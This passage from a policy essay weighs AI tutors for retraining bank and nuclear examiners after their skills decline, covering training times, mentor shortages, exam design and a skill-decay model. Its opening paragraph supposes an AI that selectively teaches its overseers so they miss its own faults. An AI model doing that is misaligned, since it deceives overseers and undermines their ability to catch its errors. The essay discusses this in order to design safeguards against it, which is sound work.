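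There seems to be no published case of an AI selectively teaching the people who oversee it. That is only mildly reassuring, since few overseers have had AI tutors and nobody appears to have looked for such cases. A tutor from an unconnected developer would be more useful against selective teaching than against errors the two AIs happen to share, because a rival has little reason to hide the first company's faults. It would not help an agency that regulates the whole AI industry, since every developer might benefit from the same gap in its staff's knowledge.

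### Human checks, known outcomes and exams

Experienced people could check the teaching material before trainees see it. The human tutors who reviewed LearnLM's messages in the British school trial found very few factual errors. But school maths has agreed answers, and those tutors knew the subject well. A veteran examiner could catch a false statement about valuations if she had first recovered her own skill, but a colleague who had spent eight years editing AI drafts might approve the AI's mistakes.

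Reviewers also tend to judge what is in front of them, so they could easily overlook what a selective tutor leaves out. A better check would be to have retired examiners list the faults they used to find, without looking at the course, and then compare their list with its exercises. This would also help catch accidental gaps. Human checking works best for a fixed set of cases, because nobody can review in advance everything a tutor will say in conversation.

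Cases with a known outcome give the agency a standard that is independent of both the AI and its own staff. Grandmasters taught by AlphaZero could test a chess idea on the board. Bank failures provide a similar check for loan review. After a bank collapses, investigators may trace where its borrowers' money came from, and a trainee can compare her finding with theirs without relying on the tutor.

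These cases also have weaknesses. Spiro used 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found that errors by models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. A recession can similarly make many loans go bad together, so trainees should learn from what investigators found in the file, not just from whether the borrower repaid.

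The AI may also have seen the outcome in training. Spiro flagged about 27% of the questions as ones whose answers the models had probably seen in training. The same risk would apply to a famous bank failure, where an AI could seem to detect circular payments when it was only repeating news coverage. Unpublished files are safer, but even the best archive contains only the faults that somebody eventually discovered.

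For files without a known outcome, the agency can at least look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the reverse. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so an examiner can detect the error without knowing the correct answer. An examiner could ask the AI in separate sessions whether a developer's payments came from sales of flats and whether they came from borrowed money. The method misses any error the AI makes consistently, so a model that always mistakes borrowed money for sales would pass.

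People should set the final exam, because an AI-written answer key would reward trainees for adopting the AI's standard. The setters also need a source of faults other than the AI's own findings. For example, experienced examiners could review a random sample of files without seeing the AI's drafts, and any faults they find in work the AI passed should go into the exam.

The exam should then give two scores, one for all the faults and another for those the AI missed. With the illustrative numbers from earlier, the untutored examiner would score 60% on both, while the tutored one would score 80% on the first and 20% on the second. An ordinary exam is too short to show this difference. If the AI misses 10% of faults, a test with twenty faults will contain about two that it missed. To get fifty, the agency would need about 500 known faults, and would need to check them again whenever it changed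 the AI.

That is a lot of work for people who may already be scarce, but it would directly test whether the fifth premise holds. The agency could use the same two scores to compare examiners who used the AI tutor with those who used an expert's written answers. If both groups did equally well on the AI's misses, the concern about inherited errors would largely disappear for that AI and that kind of file.

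### Whether textbooks and human teachers create the same problem

All teaching passes on errors as well as knowledge. Everyone who learns from the same textbook may share its mistakes, and an examiner who trained under one senior colleague may have that colleague's blind spots. Learners forgive human teachers' mistakes too. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported mistakes equally often whether they thought their tutor was a human or an AI. In both cases, they usually explained the mistakes away, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected them.

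Some of the overlap between people's errors and AI's also predates AI tutoring. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters already tended to be wrong about the same subjects as the models. The comparison covered only five subject areas, but the overlap is plausible because models learn from what people write. An examiner who has learned only from books may therefore make some of the same mistakes as the AI, so replacing the tutor with a textbook would not guarantee an independent check.

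The more important difference is that the AI teaching an examiner may also produce the work she has to check. A senior examiner doesn't usually write the loan files a trainee reviews, and a textbook doesn't draft the findings. If either of them is wrong, a fault gets through only when the bank or the AI makes a separate error that coincides with the first. When the same model teaches the examiner and drafts the findings, one gap in the model can cause both an error in the findings and her failure to notice it. The closest human equivalent is an examiner who learned the job at the bank she now supervises.

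Human teaching also varies more. Two mentors will disagree about some files, and a trainee who hears both has to decide which is right. The Navy recruits who often studied a topic with several tutors had that advantage. One AI tutor could leave every examiner with the same gap in knowledge. But an agency can test an AI tutor on thousands of files and correct it for everyone at once, which it can't do with a retired examiner's habits. No study seems to have compared how many errors people pick up from an AI, a book and a human teacher of similar accuracy.

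## How much of an agency's rebuild time faster training can remove

The invented bank supervisor needs a staff of examiners who can catch the AI's mistakes, because one person can't examine whole banks. It will have to hire some of them, since several of its best examiners have retired and reading files takes more people than editing drafts. Then it has to teach them, supervise them on real cases and certify them. The proposal's sixth premise is that training is the main cause of delay in this process, so a faster course would restore the capability much sooner.

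### How long agencies take to train overseers now

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and supervises many of those banks. Its new examiners train for three years, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). The 2025 edition states that they must meet benchmarks, complete training and pass a Technical Examination to earn a commission, the FDIC's formal certification. Trainees have traditionally spent most of the three years on real examinations, taken a few courses along the way and practised leading an examination near the end.

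The same inspector general earlier put the time from hiring to commission at about four years, according to regreport.info's *Report finds workplace environment in wake of sexual harassment charges, examiner attrition* (2024). The drop to three years may reflect a shorter programme or a different way of counting, so it isn't good evidence that people now learn faster.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its reactor inspectors up to 24 months to qualify. Under the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), trainees first complete a basic level, which allows them to carry out limited inspections under close supervision. This level takes several months, according to NRC (2023) guidance. Trainees then develop general inspection skills, learn a speciality and go before a board of at least three people for about two hours. The board mainly asks how they would handle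 a situation rather than testing their memory of technical facts.

Resident inspectors, who are stationed at a nuclear plant, can take a separate training route. According to the NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025), they need a few weeks to prepare for plant visits and several months to learn basic inspection, and then serve an apprenticeship at a plant.

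The table shows what each job requires after hiring.

| Step | FDIC bank examiner | NRC reactor inspector | NRC resident inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Courses spread over the training period | Self-study and classes, alongside practical work | A few weeks of preparation and a few required courses |
| Supervised casework | Most of the training period | Inspections, with close supervision at first | Several months of basic work, then an apprenticeship |
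| Qualification | Technical Examination | Board lasting about 2 hours | Simulated scenarios, assessed in 2 to 3 hours |
| Total | About 3 years | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |

Recruitment adds to these totals. The agencies don't publish how many hours each step takes, and instruction overlaps with casework, so nobody can say exactly how much of the time a tutor could affect. But the final assessments take only hours, and all three programmes include practical work throughout.

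Some specialists take longer to qualify. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that inspectors who check that nuclear material is accounted for could need more than two years. Few people held the qualification, and the NRC had no plan for qualifying others quickly if needed.

### What a faster tutor saves

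A tutor speeds up only the part of the rebuild that consists of learning things it can teach:

new time = untouched time + (trainable time ÷ speed-up)

Untouched time is the rebuild time that the tutor doesn't affect, and the speed-up is how many times faster people learn with the tutor. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system.

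Suppose the invented supervisor would normally need five years: one for recruiting, one for instruction and three for supervised cases. The table shows how many years different tutors would save.

| What the tutor speeds up | Recruiting | Instruction | Supervised cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Instruction, four times faster | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Instruction, instantaneous | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
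| Instruction and half the casework, four times faster | 1 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 3.125 |

In the last row, trainees cover a year and a half of casework in about four and a half months of exercises, and spend another year and a half on real cases.

A fourfold speed-up is optimistic but not absurd for instruction, given that the Navy's Digital Tutor took less than half as long as the classroom course and its graduates did better. Making the tutor even faster would save at most three more months, while moving half of the casework into exercises would save more than a year. The agency should therefore care more about how much of the job the tutor can teach than about how fast it teaches. If trainees could do all their casework four times faster, the rebuild would take two years.

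The newer examiners already work for the agency, so they skip the recruiting year. In the last row, they would need a little over two years instead of four.

The formula assumes that each step starts when the previous one ends. In practice, an agency can teach its first recruits while it is still hiring the rest, and NRC trainees begin studying on their first day. Shortening a step does not save any time overall if a longer one runs alongside it.

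The formula also leaves out people who quit, so it understates the benefit of faster training. The regreport.info article gives a turnover rate of 15.4% for FDIC examiners with two years of training. If 15% of the supervisor's recruits left every year, 21 out of 40 would remain after four years of instruction and casework. With the tutor in the last row, the agency would have its trained examiners sooner, and 28 would remain when training ended, about a third more.

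### Which cases trainees can practise

The time saved therefore depends largely on whether trainees can do half of their casework as exercises. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that people can learn to judge a situation well if it has regular patterns and they get plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, while forecasting political events years ahead meets neither, though forecasters may feel just as confident as chess players.

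Equipment faults suit this kind of learning because the same fault tends to produce the same symptoms, and a technician who replaces the right part knows within minutes that the repair worked. This helps explain why Sherlock and the Digital Tutor worked so well, and is a reason to expect less from a tutor for regulators.

When an examiner judges a bank unsound, it may be years before anyone knows whether she was right. Few banks fail, and they fail for different reasons. Unlike an electrical circuit, a bank may also be hiding the evidence, and it can hide it somewhere else once it learns what examiners look for.

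Her own actions can distort the feedback too. If she warns a bank and it raises more capital, its survival doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Kahneman and Klein give the extreme example of a doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his guesses by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease.

Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals can be expert at some parts of a job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at recognising signs of fraud. The table therefore rates five oversight tasks rather than whole jobs. Its ratings are rough estimates, because no study seems to have measured these tasks against the two conditions.

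| Task | Regular patterns | Feedback in real work | What a tutor could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a property valuation with the surveyor's report | Strong | Same day | Most of the practice |
| Trace an interest payment to its source | Strong | Days, once the bank hands over its records | Most of the practice |
| Check that equipment at a nuclear plant is set up correctly | Strong | Minutes to hours | Simulator practice, but not familiarity with the plant |
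| Decide whether a bank's patience with a borrower is concealment | Moderate, and changing | Years | Old cases to discuss with a senior examiner |
| Judge whether a whole bank is unsound | Weak | Years, if ever | A few case studies |

The invented agency could estimate its own share by having trainees record how they spend their supervised time for a few months. Half is a reasonable guess if most of that time goes on valuations and payments, but too high if most of it goes on arguing with banks about borderline loans.

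### What old cases can and can't speed up

Past cases with known outcomes shorten the wait for feedback. A trainee can judge a loan in the morning and learn by lunchtime what investigators took three years to discover. The agency would need to remove any documents dated after the original examination, because they would reveal the outcome. It should also have her record her estimate of the probability that each loan hides a loss. After fifty files, it can check whether about 80% of the loans she rated at 80% did hide one.

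An old file contains only what the original examiner asked for. If that examiner never requested the developer's bank statements, a trainee who rightly asks for them may not be able to see them. An AI tutor could invent the statements, but they wouldn't teach her about the actual bank.

Trainees can also learn only the patterns that the old cases contain, which may be few. If they study a hundred loans from the last property crash, they may learn to recognise only that crash. The agency could guard against this by testing them on cases from a different period.

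Exercises save time by making rare faults common, but this also makes a trainee's findings more reliable in training than they will be on the job. Suppose half of the practice loans hide a loss, and a trainee flags 80% of the bad loans and 10% of the sound ones. About 89% of the loans she flags will be bad. In real work, perhaps 2% of loans hide a loss. Out of 1,000 loans, she would then flag 16 of the 20 bad ones and 98 sound ones, so only 14% of her findings would be right. She is as good at telling the loans apart as before, but the banks will think she is usually wrong.

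A trainee examiner also needs practice with a realistic mix of loans, in which she may read fifty files to find one bad loan. A tutor can't shorten that practice much, because she has to get used to long runs of sound loans and learn to stay alert after forty files with nothing wrong.

### How teams relearn

Examiners work in teams, but a tutor usually teaches one person at a time. Suppose one examiner notices odd payments from a developer, while a colleague notices that the bank is short of cash. Neither finding is alarming until the two examiners tell each other what they found.

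There is little research on how teams lose and regain skills. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) searched for papers since 2012 and found 67 on skill loss in individuals but only three on teams. They therefore ran an experiment in which 27 teams of three students spent about five hours learning to manage a simulated oil-rig disaster. The students did some ten-minute missions alone, controlling everything, and others as a team, with each member in charge of one role. They came back after an average of about 73 days.

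After the break, teams whose members first did a mission alone scored 35 points lower than at the end of training, out of a possible 600, while teams that went straight into a team mission scored 93 points lower. Ten minutes of individual practice therefore seems to have prevented much of the loss, which is encouraging for tutoring. Teams also recovered quickly, averaging 299 points by their third mission after the break, compared with 279 at the end of training.

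Only ten teams started with the team mission, and every team had kept the same order during training, so the two groups had different experience from the beginning. The students also practised all three roles when they worked alone, which taught them their teammates' jobs, so a tutor that taught each examiner only her own speciality might help the team less. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier research by Nancy Cooke and colleagues that attributed lost team performance more to how members interacted than to individual ability.

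The supervisor could have its examiners practise alone first, including on each other's specialities, and then re-examine an old bank together. Joint exercises would add some time to the rebuild, but the experiment suggests they needn't add years.

### How a shortage of senior examiners slows the rebuild

Trainees can start supervised cases only when someone is free to supervise them. The NRC requires few courses for resident inspectors to qualify, but its *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) describes the process as "highly dependent" on mentors, who both teach and assess. Mentors should be highly skilled inspectors, and managers should give them time away from their normal work. An agency that has lost its skills is short of these people. At the FDIC, the inspector general found that 17% of the remaining staff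 were eligible to retire in 2026.

The formula leaves out the time trainees wait when there are too few mentors. Suppose the hypothetical agency has 40 trainees and five veterans who have recovered their skill, and each veteran can supervise four people. Only 20 trainees can start at once, so if supervised casework takes three years, the other 20 finish after six.

If exercises replace half of the casework, as in the earlier example, the first 20 trainees practise for four and a half months and then spend 18 months with the veterans. The second group practises while it waits, then works with the veterans for the next 18 months. Everyone finishes in about 3.4 years instead of six. For a single trainee with a mentor ready from the start, the same exercises would save only a little over a year.

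This may be the best case for the proposal, because a tutor helps an agency more when it has few mentors. The calculation still depends on the five veterans, who must regain their own skill before they can supervise anyone. It also assumes the tutor doesn't create extra work for them, such as correcting wrong lessons about when a bank may extend a loan.

### Access to banks and the authority to act

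Supervised casework depends on a supply of examinations, and American regulators are making examinations fewer and shorter for reasons unrelated to AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is limiting how many days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). Up to 188 community banks may qualify for examinations every 18 months instead of every 12 (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). The NRC expects changes to its oversight of nuclear plants to cut baseline inspection hours by about 38%.

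If a trainee needs a certain number of examinations and the banks she covers go from being examined every 12 months to every 18, three years of casework could take four and a half in the worst case. The delay could be shorter because an agency with fewer trainees can give each one a larger share of the examinations, and the FDIC's staff shrank by about 20% in 2025. A tutor becomes more useful when real cases are scarce, but the remaining cases also matter more, because a simulation can't teach a trainee how a particular bank's managers behave when they don't want to answer.

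A trained examiner also needs the authority to follow up what she notices. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports on new standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit supervisory lookbacks, in which supervisors revisit past activity. An examiner who wants to trace three years of a developer's interest payments may not know whether the problem is material until she has traced them, though supporters would say the standards keep examiners from wasting time on trivial matters. If the invented supervisory agency's rules prevented her from tracing the payments, the agency would have to change the rules as well as train her, and an AI tutor would not speed up the rule change.

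### Why more reliable AI leaves fewer chances to practise

The agency may want to keep using its AI on live files during the rebuild and have examiners learn from its failures. That gets harder as the AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose workers are less capable than its AI but must take over when it fails. Involving them in the work lowers output now but helps preserve their skill.

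In the model, the gap between the AI's ability and a worker's changes in each period by this fraction:

share of gap closed = (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ]

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, h is the worker's level of involvement (from 0 to 1), φ is the rate at which involved workers learn, and γ is the rate at which uninvolved workers lose skill. A negative result means the gap grows. Setting the result to zero gives the minimum involvement a worker needs to keep her skill, which is γ ÷ (φπ + γ).

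The table uses the learning rate of 0.5 and the erosion rate of 0.3 from one of the paper's illustrations.

| How often the AI fails | Involvement needed to keep skill | Share of gap closed with full involvement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 86% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.5% |

With an AI that fails 1% of the time, workers must stay almost fully involved to keep their skills from declining. Yet a firm whose workers can't leave will involve them less as it expects the AI to become more reliable, because it expects to need them less. Competition for staff can change this, because people prefer jobs that build their skills, so a firm may keep workers involved to attract them.

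These results come from assumptions, not data. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most when the AI works often enough to learn from and fails often enough to give them practice. The need for more involvement holds under only some of the other assumptions they test. The model also does not include a tutor. An agency with a good archive can give examiners bad loans to find even when the live AI rarely fails, which weakens the link between the AI's reliability and the practice examiners get.

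The model is also too optimistic about oversight in another way. In the model, the worker takes over when the AI fails, so each failure gives her practice. A loan-review AI usually fails by passing a bad loan unnoticed, so nobody learns from the failure. The supervisor would therefore do better to switch the AI off for a random sample of live files than to wait for it to fail. Examiners would work more slowly on those files, and the agency should include the extra staff time in the cost of the rebuild.

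### Whether AI could shorten the other steps too

A defender of the proposal can reply that, besides teaching, AI could sort job applications, match trainees with mentors and arrange site visits. If it halved the supervisor's recruiting time, the 3.125-year rebuild would take about 2.6 years. The six months saved are twice what the agency would gain by making instruction instantaneous instead of four times faster.

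Some administration can certainly be improved. The NRC's auditors found qualification records for only 85 of 148 staff in the two main systems. Managers produced 15 more and said that 41 people were still in training, but they had no records for the other seven. An agency in that position could lose weeks finding out who can supervise whom.

Qualification could also start sooner. Resident inspectors at the NRC can ask to be assessed on each task as soon as they feel ready, so fast learners don't have to wait for a course to end. The NRC also tells managers to give credit for earlier experience where possible. Inspectors whose qualifications lapsed because they missed refresher training can inspect independently again once they meet the refresher conditions. The invented supervisor could use a similar rule for its veterans, but it should add an unaided test so that they don't requalify before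 regaining their skill.

Other delays come from hiring limits and staffing needs, not from a lack of information. In 2025, the president directed US agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left. Under such a rule, the supervisor would have to lose 80 people before it could hire 20 examiners, even if AI sped up the review of applications. Entry-level inspectors in one NRC region also normally complete two rotations of three to six months, and the timing depends partly on where the agency needs people.

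Agencies under pressure may also skip steps instead of speeding them up. In 2023, the NRC's inspector general found that resident inspectors in one region were inspecting spent-fuel storage without the proper qualifications. If an agency shortens its qualification process, it should reduce waiting time but keep the test, particularly for people taught by the same AI they will be checking. It can also design a faster route to qualification before it needs one, which the NRC had not done for its nuclear-material inspectors in 2021.

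Even a rebuild of 2.6 years leaves a long period of weak supervision. In the early 1980s, a regional supervisor of American savings and loan institutions, which mainly made home loans, lost all but two of its field agents, leaving those two responsible for almost 500 institutions. Bank Director's *FDIC Staffing Shortages Could Impact Banks* describes Federal Reserve Board research that found the supervisor took at least two years to rebuild its expertise. In the meantime, institutions that went without supervision took more risks than those examined regularly.
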